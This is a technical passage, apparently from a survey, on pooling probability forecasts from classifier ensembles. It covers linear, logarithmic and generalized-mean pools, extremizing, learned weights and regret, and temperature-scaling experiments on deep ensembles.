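The logarithmic pool lets one member nearly rule out an outcome by giving it a probability close to zero, which is useful when that member's certainty is justified. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under the first bed and the other under the second, and neither finds it. Their forecasts are (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%) and (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%). The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

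The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether Bayesian updating happens before or after pooling, a property that statisticians call *external Bayesianality*. Suppose the clinic gets a blood test result that is three times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The logarithmic pool gives 0.917 whether the clinic updates both members and then pools, or pools and then updates. The linear pool gives 0.891 if the clinic updates first and 0.900 if it pools first.

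The linear pool has a different kind of consistency. Its probability for a class depends only on the members' probabilities for that class, so splitting or merging the other classes doesn't change it. If two forecasts give sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%), the linear pool gives sunshine 67.5%. The logarithmic pool gives it 75%, but only 68% if cloudy and rainy are first merged into "not sunny". This matters for classifiers whose lists of classes are somewhat arbitrary, such as a skin-lesion model that might have either two or seven diagnoses.

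With more than two classes, the linear pool is the only rule that returns a unanimous forecast unchanged and treats each class separately. It is not externally Bayesian, so no rule has all three properties.

### Every order from 0 to 1 is safe under cross-entropy

The linear and logarithmic pools belong to a continuous family. For an order r and m members, take the generalized mean of the members' probabilities for each class,

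M_r(k) = ((p_1(k)^r + … + p_m(k)^r) / m)^(1/r)

and divide it by Z_r, the sum of M_r(k) over all classes. Order 1 is the linear pool. As r approaches 0, M_r becomes the geometric mean, which gives the logarithmic pool. Very large orders pick out the maximum for each class and very negative ones the minimum. For the X-ray, an order of 0.5 gives 0.767.

Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that for any order from 0 to 1 and any class k,

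ln pool_r(k) ≥ (1/m) Σ_i ln p_i(k)

So whichever class is true, the pool's cross-entropy is never higher than the members' average. The proof has two steps:

1. A generalized mean of order 0 or more is at least as large as the geometric mean. Hence ln M_r(k) is at least the average of the ln p_i(k).
2. A generalized mean of order 1 or less is at most the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to 1 over the classes. Hence Z_r is at most 1, and dividing by it can only raise the result.

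The same argument works for unequal weights that sum to 1.

Outside this range, one of the two steps fails. Below 0, the first step fails at points where the members disagree. For example, suppose two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 in a two-class problem. Taking the minimum for each class gives 0.01 for the true class and 0.1 for the other, which rescale to 0.09 and 0.91. The pool's cross-entropy is 2.40, higher than the members' average of 2.36.

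For orders above 1, the second step fails at points where the members agree on the probability of the true class. For example, if two members give (0.9, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and the first class is true, taking the maximum gives (0.9, 0.07, 0.07). These values sum to 1.04, so normalizing them lowers the first class to 0.865. The cross-entropy rises from 0.105 to 0.145, although both members gave the true class 0.9. The same forecasts violate the inequality for every order above 1, though by less for orders close to 1.

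The theorem makes no assumption about how the members were trained, so it covers members trained under different losses. But it compares the pool with the average member, and a good model can do better alone than in a pool with a poor one. The theorem also gives a range of safe orders but doesn't identify the best order, which has sometimes been slightly above 1 in experiments.

It does not carry over to the Brier score either. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the order-0.5 forecast of 0.767 has a squared error of 0.589, which is higher than the members' average squared error of 0.585.

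### How much the members' disagreement is worth

The size of the gain from a matched pool depends only on how much the members disagree. For squared error and a plain average, Krogh and Vedelsby showed this in 1994. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend it to a wide family of losses that includes cross-entropy:

loss(truth, pool) = average loss(truth, member) − average loss(pool, member)

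The last term is the *diversity* of the members. It doesn't involve the true class, so we can compute it without labels. For the X-ray under the Brier score, each member is 0.15 from the linear pool, so the diversity is 0.15², which the table rounds to 0.023.

The equation holds only if the pool is the forecast that minimises the average of loss(pool, member), which is the matched pool. With a linear pool and cross-entropy, the pool's loss is still never higher than the members' average loss, but the gain depends on the label, which is why the table has both 0.020 and 0.223. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) gives a lower limit on this gain, based on the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class. For the X-ray, the limit is 0.014 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.070 otherwise, so it is valid but loose.

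Accuracy has no such decomposition. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any pooling rule, the accuracy gain cannot be computed from the members' disagreement alone. Disagreement can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on which members are right.

More diversity is not always better, because the average member's loss matters too. Wood and colleagues compared a pool of small networks, with 20 hidden units each, to a pool of larger ones, with 100 each, on images of handwritten digits, using cross-entropy to judge them all. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made the better pool because each was better on its own.

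One part of their theory is relevant to mixed losses. Members from different model families have different typical predictions, even averaged over many possible training sets. Wood and colleagues call this difference *disparity* and show that it makes the pool's bias (the error of its typical prediction) smaller than the members' average bias. Pooling members that differ only by chance reduces variance but leaves the bias unchanged, because they have no disparity.

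Networks trained under different losses should also have some disparity, although this is an inference from the theorem. That disparity isn't necessarily a benefit. The X-ray in the previous section has a true probability of 0.906, and a fully trained cross-entropy model typically gives 0.906 while a focal model gives 0.70. Their biases in squared error are 0 and 0.042, an average of 0.021. The linear pool's bias is 0.011, half the average, but the cross-entropy model alone has none. Much of the apparent gain from mixing losses may likewise come from one model diluting an error in another that a formula could have removed.

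### When the members had different losses

In all of these theorems, the score is the one used to judge the pooled forecast, and the members are treated only as probability distributions. Suppose one network was trained with cross-entropy and another with the Brier score. The matched pool is logarithmic if the clinic judges the result by cross-entropy and linear if it judges by the Brier score, and swapping the training losses would not change this.

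Averaging the Brier g of one member and the logarithmic g of the other, to match their training losses, gives a combined probability that depends on the version of the Brier score. The Brier g of a 0.9 forecast is 1.6 if the score has two terms and 0.8 if it has one. The logarithmic g of a 0.6 forecast is 0.41. Averaging the Brier and logarithmic values and converting back from log-odds gives 0.73 with the two-term score and 0.65 with the one-term score, although the two versions are otherwise equivalent.

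Training losses still matter indirectly, because they affect what the members' probabilities mean and where their errors are.

**Improper losses.** Building a matched pool requires a score for which honest reporting is optimal. Focal loss is not such a score, so its raw outputs have no matched pool. Once the correction formula turns them into probabilities, the focal loss of the uncorrected outputs is a proper loss for the corrected ones and has a matched pool. With γ = 2 and corrected probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, this pool gives about 0.795. But few people would want to judge forecasts by focal loss, and the corrected probabilities can go directly into a linear or logarithmic pool. Hinge-loss scores also have no matched pool until Platt scaling turns them into probabilities.

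Training with the Brier score does little to correct errors in probabilities near 0. If the true probability is 1% and a network gives 0.1%, the error adds only 0.00008 to its expected Brier score, against 0.014 for cross-entropy. If the other member of the pool gives 50%, the error moves the logarithmic pool from 9.1% to 3.1%, but the linear pool only from 25.5% to 25.1%. A network trained with the Brier score may therefore be a poor candidate for a logarithmic pool, even though that is the matched pool under cross-entropy. This is an inference from the shapes of the losses and needs testing on real networks.

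The score also determines what counts as overconfidence and how to reduce it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defines shrinking a forecast as pooling it with the uniform distribution, using the pool that matches the score. Shrinking 2% halfway towards 50% gives 26% under the Brier score but 12.5% under the logarithmic score, where it is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. The same work proves that some amount of shrinking would have improved a set of forecasts exactly when their actual score was worse than the forecaster expected. Under cross-entropy, a member therefore needs a temperature above 1 before pooling if its NLL on held-out cases is higher than the average entropy of its own forecasts.

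### Learning the weights

Equal weights are only a default, and the clinic may want to learn from past cases how much to trust each member. With a fixed set of labelled cases, this is easy for the logarithmic pool. Its cross-entropy on a case with true class y is

−Σ_i w_i ln p_i(y) + ln Σ_k exp(Σ_i w_i ln p_i(k))

The first term is linear in the weights and the second is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the loss is convex in the weights for any matched pool, but it may not be for a mismatched one. For example, suppose a logarithmic pool is judged by the Brier score, and its two members give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 to an event that happens. Putting all the weight on the first member gives a squared error of 0.81, and putting it all on the second gives 0.25. If the loss were convex, equal weights would give at most the average of these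 errors, 0.53, but they give a pooled probability of 0.25 and a squared error of 0.56.

The formula above stays convex even if the weights don't have to sum to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls the result a generalized logarithmic pool and describes a setting in which it is exactly right. In that setting, both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and each member sees a signal that follows a bell curve. The signals have the same spreads and correlations whether or not the event happens, but their averages have opposite signs in the two cases.

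Free weights are useful when the members were trained under different losses because they can correct a distortion in one member. In the example with a true probability of 0.906, the focal member's log-odds are too small by a factor of about 2.7. Weights of 0.5 on the cross-entropy member and 1.375 on the focal member give a combined probability of 0.909, while equal weights of 0.5 give 0.83. Someone who fitted the weights on held-out X-rays would get roughly this result without knowing which loss the second model had used, though a single factor per member works less well with many classes.

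Learning the weights is harder when cases arrive one at a time and the clinic must set the weights before seeing each forecast. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the clinic's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. A standard method adjusts the weights slightly after each case, in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that case. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, for a matched pool with a bounded score such as the Brier score, this method keeps regret within a constant times √T after T cases. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes.

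Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so against an unrestricted adversary, no method of choosing the logarithmic pool's weights can guarantee that regret (the pool's extra loss compared with the best fixed weights) grows more slowly than the number of cases, T. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves this using a pool of two members. Suppose the first member has at least half the weight. On the first of 100 cases, it gives a probability of e^(−100) to the class that turns out to be true, while the second member gives 0.5. The pool's loss on that case is at least about 50, and the second member's is 0.69. If the second member is perfect from then on, the pool can never make up the difference. The linear pool avoids this problem because its probability for a class is always at least any member's probability times that member's weight. For the linear pool, there are methods whose regret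 grows only with the logarithm of T.

A slightly weaker form of the guarantee holds if the members are calibrated. When a calibrated member gives a class a probability of 0.001, that class is the correct one in only one in a thousand such cases, so large losses are rare. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives a method whose expected regret then grows at most as √T log T. Approximate calibration is enough if no member understates the probability of any class by more than a constant factor.

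Whether a model meets this condition depends on its training loss, though this is again an inference. With two classes, a model that has fully minimised focal loss meets it, because it overstates small probabilities and never understates a large one by more than a factor of 2. Label smoothing with λ = 0.1 understates a probability by at most a factor of 1.11. Losses that push outputs to 0 or 1, such as the Dice loss and mean absolute error, can violate the condition badly. With unlimited data, models trained with the Brier score or cross-entropy would meet it, but the Brier score only weakly penalises violations for rare classes.

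A practical safeguard is to set a floor, such as 0.001, under every member's probabilities. The generalized-mean theorem implies that the logarithmic pool's probabilities can't then fall below 0.001 either, so its loss on any one case is at most 6.9. Because the loss is bounded, the √T guarantee applies without any assumption about calibration. The drawback is that a member can no longer assign a probability above 99.9%, even when that confidence is justified.

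## Why a pool of calibrated models is not calibrated, and what extremizing corrects

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a linear pool (a weighted average) of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness if at least two of the forecasts with nonzero weight ever differ. The pooled probabilities are too close to the base rate.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Let y be 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for a healthy one, and let p̄ be the linear pool, Σ_i w_i p_i. If member i is calibrated, the patients to whom it gives a probability of p_i have an average y of p_i, so y·p_i and p_i² have the same average over all patients. Multiplying by w_i and adding up the members gives

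average of y·p̄ = average of Σ_i w_i p_i²

If the pool were calibrated too, the left side would also equal the average of p̄². But

Σ_i w_i p_i² − p̄² = Σ_i w_i (p_i − p̄)²

and the right side is positive for every patient on whom the members disagree. So the pool can be calibrated only if the members always agree.

The average of that last term, D, is the members' diversity under the Brier score, and it also shows how large the error is. Let V be the variance of the pooled probabilities across patients. The straight line that best predicts y from p̄ passes through the base rate with a slope of

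1 + D / V

while a calibrated pool would have a slope of 1. Outcomes therefore lie further from the base rate than the pooled probabilities do, and more disagreement makes the gap wider.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the theorem to forecasts of any quantity, such as next quarter's economic growth, and explained it in terms of information. The more information a calibrated forecaster uses, the more their forecasts vary from case to case. An average never varies more than its most variable member, so it can't reflect more information than the best-informed member has. The median has a similar problem.

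### A condition for any pooling rule

The theorem covers only the linear pool. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a condition for any rule that combines several forecasts into one. If the true frequency of the event, given all the members' outputs, is a function φ(s) of the pooled value s alone, then the pool is calibrated exactly when φ(s) = s for every value of s that occurs.

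In their example, two models each give either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half the time when they differ. Each model is calibrated, because when one gives 0.25, the other is equally likely to give 0.25 or 0.75, so the event's frequency is the average of 0 and 0.5. The same reasoning applies at 0.75. But the linear pool gives 0.25 to events that never happen and 0.75 to events that always do. Here D and V are both 1/32, so the slope is 2, and doubling the pool's distance from one half makes it perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the pool's log-odds by a finite factor can't do this, because it never turns 0.25 into 0 or 0.75 into 1.

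A pool can also lose information. A pooled value of 0.5 might come from two models that both give 0.5 or from one that gives 0.1 and one that gives 0.9, and the event may be more frequent in one case than in the other. Recalibrating the pool corrects the probability on average over both cases, but only a rule that uses the separate forecasts can give them different probabilities.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado simulated the effect with two logistic regressions, each using one of two input variables. Both had the same loss and were nearly calibrated, but their average was clearly less calibrated. They also tested a real data set of German credit applicants, where the members were a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees). But there the average's calibration error was 0.013, between the members' 0.012 and 0.014. The theorem does not apply to this case because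 neither member was perfectly calibrated.

Changing the weights doesn't always make an ensemble of neural networks calibrated either. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether any weighted average of a set of classifiers is calibrated. The test searches for the weights with the lowest calibration error, then compares that error with the errors expected by chance if some weighted average were calibrated. Ensembles of deep networks often failed. This is evidence about ensembles in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns calibrated models, because deep networks can be miscalibrated individually.

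### Two clues

Suppose that half of the clinic's patients have pneumonia. One model sees only the X-ray and the other only a blood test. Each looks for a warning sign that appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, so the sign has a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that finds its sign gives 0.8, a model that doesn't gives 0.2, and both are calibrated. If the two signs are independent given the patient's condition, 200 patients divide up as follows:

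| Signs found | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Frequency of pneumonia | Linear or logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One | 32 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 4 | 64 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.94. The odds are 1 to 1 before any evidence, and each of the two signs multiplies them by 4, which makes them 16 to 1. Both pools give odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. The correct log-odds are 2.77, so the right extremizing factor is 2.

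Suppose both models look at the same sign on the same X-ray. They always agree, so a second 0.8 adds nothing to the first, and the right extremizing factor is 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) makes the same point with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two forecasters see a randomly chosen coin land heads, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. The combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

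A single pair of forecasts can't distinguish these situations, but many pairs can. In the clinic, models with separate clues disagree on about a third of patients, and models with the same clue never disagree. The slope formula uses this difference. With separate clues, D is 0.0288 and V is 0.0612, so the slope is 1.47, and 0.5 + 1.47 × 0.3 is 0.94. (The factor is 1.47 on the probability scale and 2 on the log-odds scale, so a factor means little unless its scale is given.)

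### Measuring from the base rate

With m independent clues and any base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

correct log-odds = l_0 + m × (l̄ − l_0)

where l_0 is the log-odds of the base rate and l̄ is the average of the members' log-odds, which for two classes is the logarithmic pool. The correct answer is therefore the logarithmic pool extremized by m away from the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain why. Every member's forecast already includes the base rate, so adding up m forecasts counts it m times, and m − 1 of those have to come out again.

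If two calibrated models with independent clues both forecast a 30% chance of rain in Phoenix, where the base rate is 10%, the right combination is 62%. This doubles the forecast's distance from the base rate in log odds. Doubling its distance from one half instead gives only 16%.

Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, describe a similar failure among human forecasters. If a group starts from a shared prior of 0.7 and its private evidence lowers the average forecast to 0.6, the usual transformation pushes the forecast up towards 1, even though the evidence lowered it. Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior by asking each person to guess the others' average forecast, and then extremize away from that prior. For a classifier, the observed class frequencies usually give the base rate directly.

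### Partly shared information

Most groups of forecasters share some but not all of their evidence. In the model by Satopää and colleagues, the outcome depends on the sum of many small pieces of evidence, and the prior is one half. Each of m forecasters sees a fraction δ of the evidence, and any two share a fraction λ of what each sees.

The calculation uses *probits* instead of log-odds. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left, so 0.5 has a probit of 0 and 0.8 has a probit of 0.84. Averaging probits gives almost the same pool as averaging log-odds. The best forecast then multiplies the average probit by

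g √(1 − δ) / √(1 − δg), where g = m / (1 + (m − 1)λ)

The number g is roughly how many independent members the group is worth. If each member sees 10% of the evidence, the factors are:

| Evidence that two members share | Factor for 2 members | Factor for 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | no limit (together they know everything) |
| 20% | 1.73 | 4.23 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.10 |
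| All | 1 | 1 |

When members share 90% of their evidence, the extremizing factor should be only about 1.12, even with an unlimited number of members. This agrees with the finding from forecasting tournaments that teams of expert forecasters who work together need little or no extremizing.

Extremizing by a single factor is sometimes the wrong kind of correction. Satopää and Ungar simulated five calibrated forecasters of a continuous quantity, who used between 12% and 20% of the available information. When the forecasters' information did not overlap, the fitted factor was 5.0, and it cut the mean squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20, almost the lowest possible. When their information overlapped heavily, the factor was 1.3, and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, although 0.68 was possible.

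In the high-overlap case, the first forecaster knew only what all the others also knew. The best combination adds up the other four forecasts, which counts the shared information four times, and then subtracts the first forecast three times. No pool with positive weights can do this, whatever its extremizing factor. So a calibrated member can need a negative weight, because its forecast shows how much evidence the others share.

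### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is to pass the linear pool through a curve fitted to past outcomes:

beta-transformed pool = B_{α,β}(Σ_i w_i p_i)

Here B_{α,β} is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, and α and β set its shape. When both are 1, the curve is a straight line and gives the ordinary linear pool. When both are equal and above 1, the curve is S-shaped and moves probabilities away from one half. Setting both to 3 turns 0.80 into 0.942, almost exactly the correct answer in the two-clue example. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that this transformation is nearly indistinguishable from multiplying the pool's log-odds by a factor when both are fitted to the same data.

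When α and β are unequal, the curve pushes probabilities away from a point other than 50%. With α = 2 and β = 5, a pooled 10% becomes 11% and a pooled 30% becomes 58%, which would suit Phoenix fairly well. The weights, α and β are all fitted to past cases, and the pooled models don't have to be calibrated.

In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan apply the same transformation to forecasts of a whole distribution, such as the distribution of tomorrow's temperature. The transformation is still used, but *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes it as less widespread than the linear pool.

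### When the pool should be less extreme

Lichtendahl and colleagues call a combination *antiextremizing* unless it is on the same side of the base rate as the average forecast and further from it. One cause is shared information. In their example, two experts who start out knowing nothing about the default rate estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each has seen two past loans. The first saw two defaults and gives 3/4, and the second saw one default and gives 1/2, so the average is 0.625.

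If the experts saw four different loans, then three of the four defaulted and the right forecast is 0.667. If they had one loan in common, they saw only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right forecast is 0.6. The same two forecasts therefore require extremizing in the first case and antiextremizing in the second.

Antiextremizing can also be right when the evidence is independent, if the members are on opposite sides of the base rate (*bracketing*). Suppose one model gives a 2% chance of rain in Phoenix and the other gives 30%. Their average is 16%, above the base rate of 10%. But the evidence against rain is stronger than the evidence for it, and Bayes' theorem gives 7%. Extremizing the average would move it further above 7%. The logarithmic pool, at 9%, is at least on the correct side of the base rate.

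*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022) fitted a combination rule of this type to several public data sets. The rule antiextremized 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and it antiextremized much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Applying a single factor above 1 to every case would therefore have moved many of these forecasts in the wrong direction.

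### Extremizing is temperature scaling

For two classes, extremizing away from one half by a factor γ is the same as temperature scaling at temperature 1/γ, because both multiply the log-odds by γ. The two-clue example therefore needs a temperature of 0.5. Temperature scaling also extends extremizing to any number of classes, with the uniform distribution in place of one half.

Extremizing away from a different base rate takes one more number. Peker and Wilkening write the general form as

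new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + τ

and setting τ to (1 − γ) × l_0 keeps the base rate fixed. For Phoenix with a factor of 2, τ is 2.20. With more than two classes, each class gets its own constant, (1 − γ) times the logarithm of its base rate. A plain temperature has no such constant, so on a problem with a rare class it can push in the wrong direction.

In a logarithmic pool, extremizing is the same as letting the weights sum to more than 1, so fitting the weights on held-out cases without constraining their sum also fits the extremizing factor.

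A temperature fitted to a pool combines the correction for the members' own miscalibration with the extremizing that the pool needs, and these usually work in opposite directions. If every member is overconfident and needs a temperature of 1.5, and the logarithmic pool of the corrected members needs extremizing by 1.1, the pool of the uncorrected members needs a temperature of 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. A fitted temperature above 1 therefore doesn't show that the members had no separate information. It also matters whether the temperature is fitted before or after pooling, and experiments with neural network ensembles have compared the two directly.

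### What this means for members with different losses

Two networks trained on the same X-rays with different losses are more like the models that share a clue than the models with separate clues, because both receive the whole image and learned from the same labels. They can still use different parts of the image, and Satopää and colleagues count only the information a forecaster uses, so the networks' information may overlap only partly. However, Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up similar features from a training set. In the Satopää model, 90% overlap between two members justifies an extremizing factor of about 1.06, which raises a pooled probability of 0.80 to 0.81.

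If the members are calibrated, we can estimate the slope from the formula without labels. Suppose that the two networks' probabilities typically differ by 0.10 and that the pooled probabilities have a variance of 0.10. Then D = 0.05² = 0.0025, and the slope is 1.025. A slope of 1.2 would require a typical difference of 0.28, which is very large for two models of the same images.

The estimate is valid only if both members are calibrated, and training them under different losses can violate that condition. In the earlier focal-loss example, extremizing the logarithmic pool by a factor of about 1.46 only corrected one member's distortion. Once the clinic corrects the focal model, the two members agree, and the factor falls to 1. Random variation in training also causes disagreement that contains no evidence about the patient, and treating that disagreement as separate information would make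 the pool overconfident.

The loan and car data in the preprint by Lichtendahl and colleagues come closer to this situation than any simulation. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another) on the same records, so the members differed in their whole algorithm and not just in the loss. They measured cross-entropy on held-out cases but not calibration error:

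| Method | Defaults on 1.06 million home loans | Defects in 73,000 used cars |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Rescaled average of log-odds | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' rule | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their rule gave a more extreme probability than the average forecast in about 80% of cases in both data sets, but its cross-entropy was only 0.1% to 0.2% lower than that of a linear pool with well-chosen weights. The beta-transformed pool did worse than that linear pool, even though the linear pool is a special case of it.

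On small data sets, a single factor is safer than a more flexible correction, which can make the forecasts much worse. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted a smooth rising curve to the averaged credit forecasts, the cross-entropy on held-out applicants rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

An extremizing factor closer to 1 takes more held-out data to detect. If the right factor is 2, about 94 of every 100 patients with a pooled probability of 0.80 will have pneumonia, and a hundred such patients are enough to show that 0.80 is too low. If the right factor is 1.06, about 81 will, and distinguishing that rate from 80 in 100 takes nearly 4,000 such patients. Even then, the correction would lower the average cross-entropy on those patients by only about 0.0005.

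## Experiments with members that share a loss

In the experiments below, every member minimises the same loss, usually cross-entropy, and the members differ only in random seed, architecture or input. This isolates the effect of the pooling rule. The experiments also bear on whether to fit a temperature before or after pooling, a question from the last section.

### Calibrating before or after pooling

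The basic experiments are a few years old. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared four procedures for a linear pool of neural networks:

1. Average the networks' probabilities and change nothing else.
2. Fit a separate temperature to each network on held-out data, then average.
3. Fit one temperature for all the networks, chosen so that the average of the scaled outputs has the lowest NLL.
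4. Average first, then fit one temperature to the average.

The table gives their results for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 with the same loss. ECE is in percentage points throughout this section.

| Procedure | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, no temperature | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single networks, own temperatures | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
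| Average only | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Own temperatures, then average | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the networks before averaging them gave the worst pool on every measure except accuracy, which was the same for all three pools. Averaging the raw networks was better, because their overconfidence partly offset the drop in confidence that averaging causes. Fitting the temperature after averaging was best, but most of the improvement in NLL came from the averaging.

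The single networks with their own temperatures had a lower ECE than the best pool (2.1 against 3.4) but a far higher NLL. Someone who chose by ECE alone would reject a pool that makes about a quarter fewer mistakes.

### Why calibrated members make a cautious pool

Wu and Gales (2021) give a simple inequality that explains the fourth row of the table. The linear pool's confidence is the average probability that the members give to the pool's top class. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the pool's, so the pool is never more confident than its members are on average. It is less confident whenever a member gives another class a higher probability than it gives the pool's top class. For example, members that give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) have confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, but their linear pool has a confidence of only 0.5.

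This sets a lower bound on the pool's calibration error, which we can calculate for Rahaman and Thiery's networks. With their own temperatures, the networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 2.1, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%. The pool's average confidence can't have been higher than that, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so its ECE had to be at least 5.5. The measured ECE was 13.2, presumably because the networks often disagreed about the top class.

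The inequality does not hold for the logarithmic pool, which gave the third bed a probability of 94.6% in the earlier example although neither expert was more than 50% confident. With this pool, fitting one shared temperature before pooling is the same as fitting it afterwards, because dividing every logit by a number also divides their average by that number.

### Small data sets and small validation sets

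Rahaman and Thiery focused mainly on small training sets. For each one, they trained 30 networks using *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging them makes this worse. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the plain average raised accuracy from 66.5% to 70.7% and lowered the NLL from 1.04 to 0.96, but it also raised the ECE from 7.3 to 13.9. The same pattern appeared on all five small data sets they report in detail.

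Most of the increase in ECE came from adding the first few members. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3 for one network, 12.4 for a pool of four and 13.9 for a pool of fifteen, while the Brier score kept improving slightly.

A single temperature fitted to the pool reduced the CIFAR-10 ECE to 4.9 and the NLL to 0.92. Rahaman and Thiery fitted it on only 50 held-out images and repeated the fit with 50 different sets of 50 images. The standard deviation between fits was about 2.9 points for the ECE but only 0.005 for the Brier score. Fifty images are therefore enough to improve the probabilities overall, but not to give a consistent calibration error. They also tried fitting the temperature on the training images, which would have removed the need for held-out images, but this did not give better-calibrated probabilities.

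Fitting one shared temperature before averaging worked about as well as fitting one afterwards. The shared temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging then lowered confidence by about the same amount. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping the most extreme members before averaging, did not consistently improve results.

### When a temperature does not help

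Wu and Gales tested pools of ten networks each on CIFAR-100, using four architectures. They fitted temperatures either to the members before averaging or to the average, minimising ECE on 5,000 held-out images.

| Architecture (accuracy of the pool) | ECE: none | ECE: before | ECE: after | NLL: none | NLL: before | NLL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (49.2%) | 11.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.974 | 1.964 | 1.929 |
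| DenseNet-100 (81.3%) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.670 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121 (82.7%) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet (83.5%) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.612 |

The temperature made a large difference to LeNet, a small network, and a modest one to the Wide ResNet. It made no difference to DenseNet-121, whose pool was already about as well calibrated as the others were after scaling. For DenseNet-100, it improved the ECE but worsened the NLL. That can happen when the fit minimises ECE, which measures calibration only for the top class, whereas NLL depends on the probability of the true class, whatever its rank. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.04 points.

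The gap between "before" and "after" is much smaller here than in Rahaman and Thiery's table, probably because Wu and Gales chose the "before" temperatures to calibrate the pool, whereas Rahaman and Thiery's separate temperatures calibrated each network on its own. If so, the output on which the temperature is fitted matters more than when the temperature is applied.

Wu and Gales also tried six temperatures for the pool, one for each range of confidence. This lowered the ECE further for DenseNet-100 and the Wide ResNet (to 1.3 and 1.2) but not for the other two.

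A newer study covers more kinds of data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, averaged the probabilities of four or eight networks on four tasks and compared separate temperatures with one shared temperature. They fitted the temperatures by NLL. These are their results with 5% of the training data held out for the fit, with ECE first and NLL in brackets:

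| Task | No temperature | Separate temperatures | One shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.9 (0.134) | 1.3 (0.136) | 0.5 (0.133) |
| NCI1 chemical compounds | 2.8 (0.440) | 4.8 (0.443) | 3.9 (0.443) |
| Covertype forest data | 0.3 (0.086) | 0.2 (0.086) | 0.2 (0.086) |
| AG News articles | 2.1 (0.235) | 4.2 (0.242) | 2.1 (0.234) |

Separate temperatures made the ECE worse on three of the four tasks and doubled it on AG News. The shared temperature was never worse than separate ones, but it clearly improved on no scaling only on CIFAR-10. Fredsgaard and Schmidt count AG News among the improvements, but their table shows no gain there. Error rates changed by at most 0.04 points.

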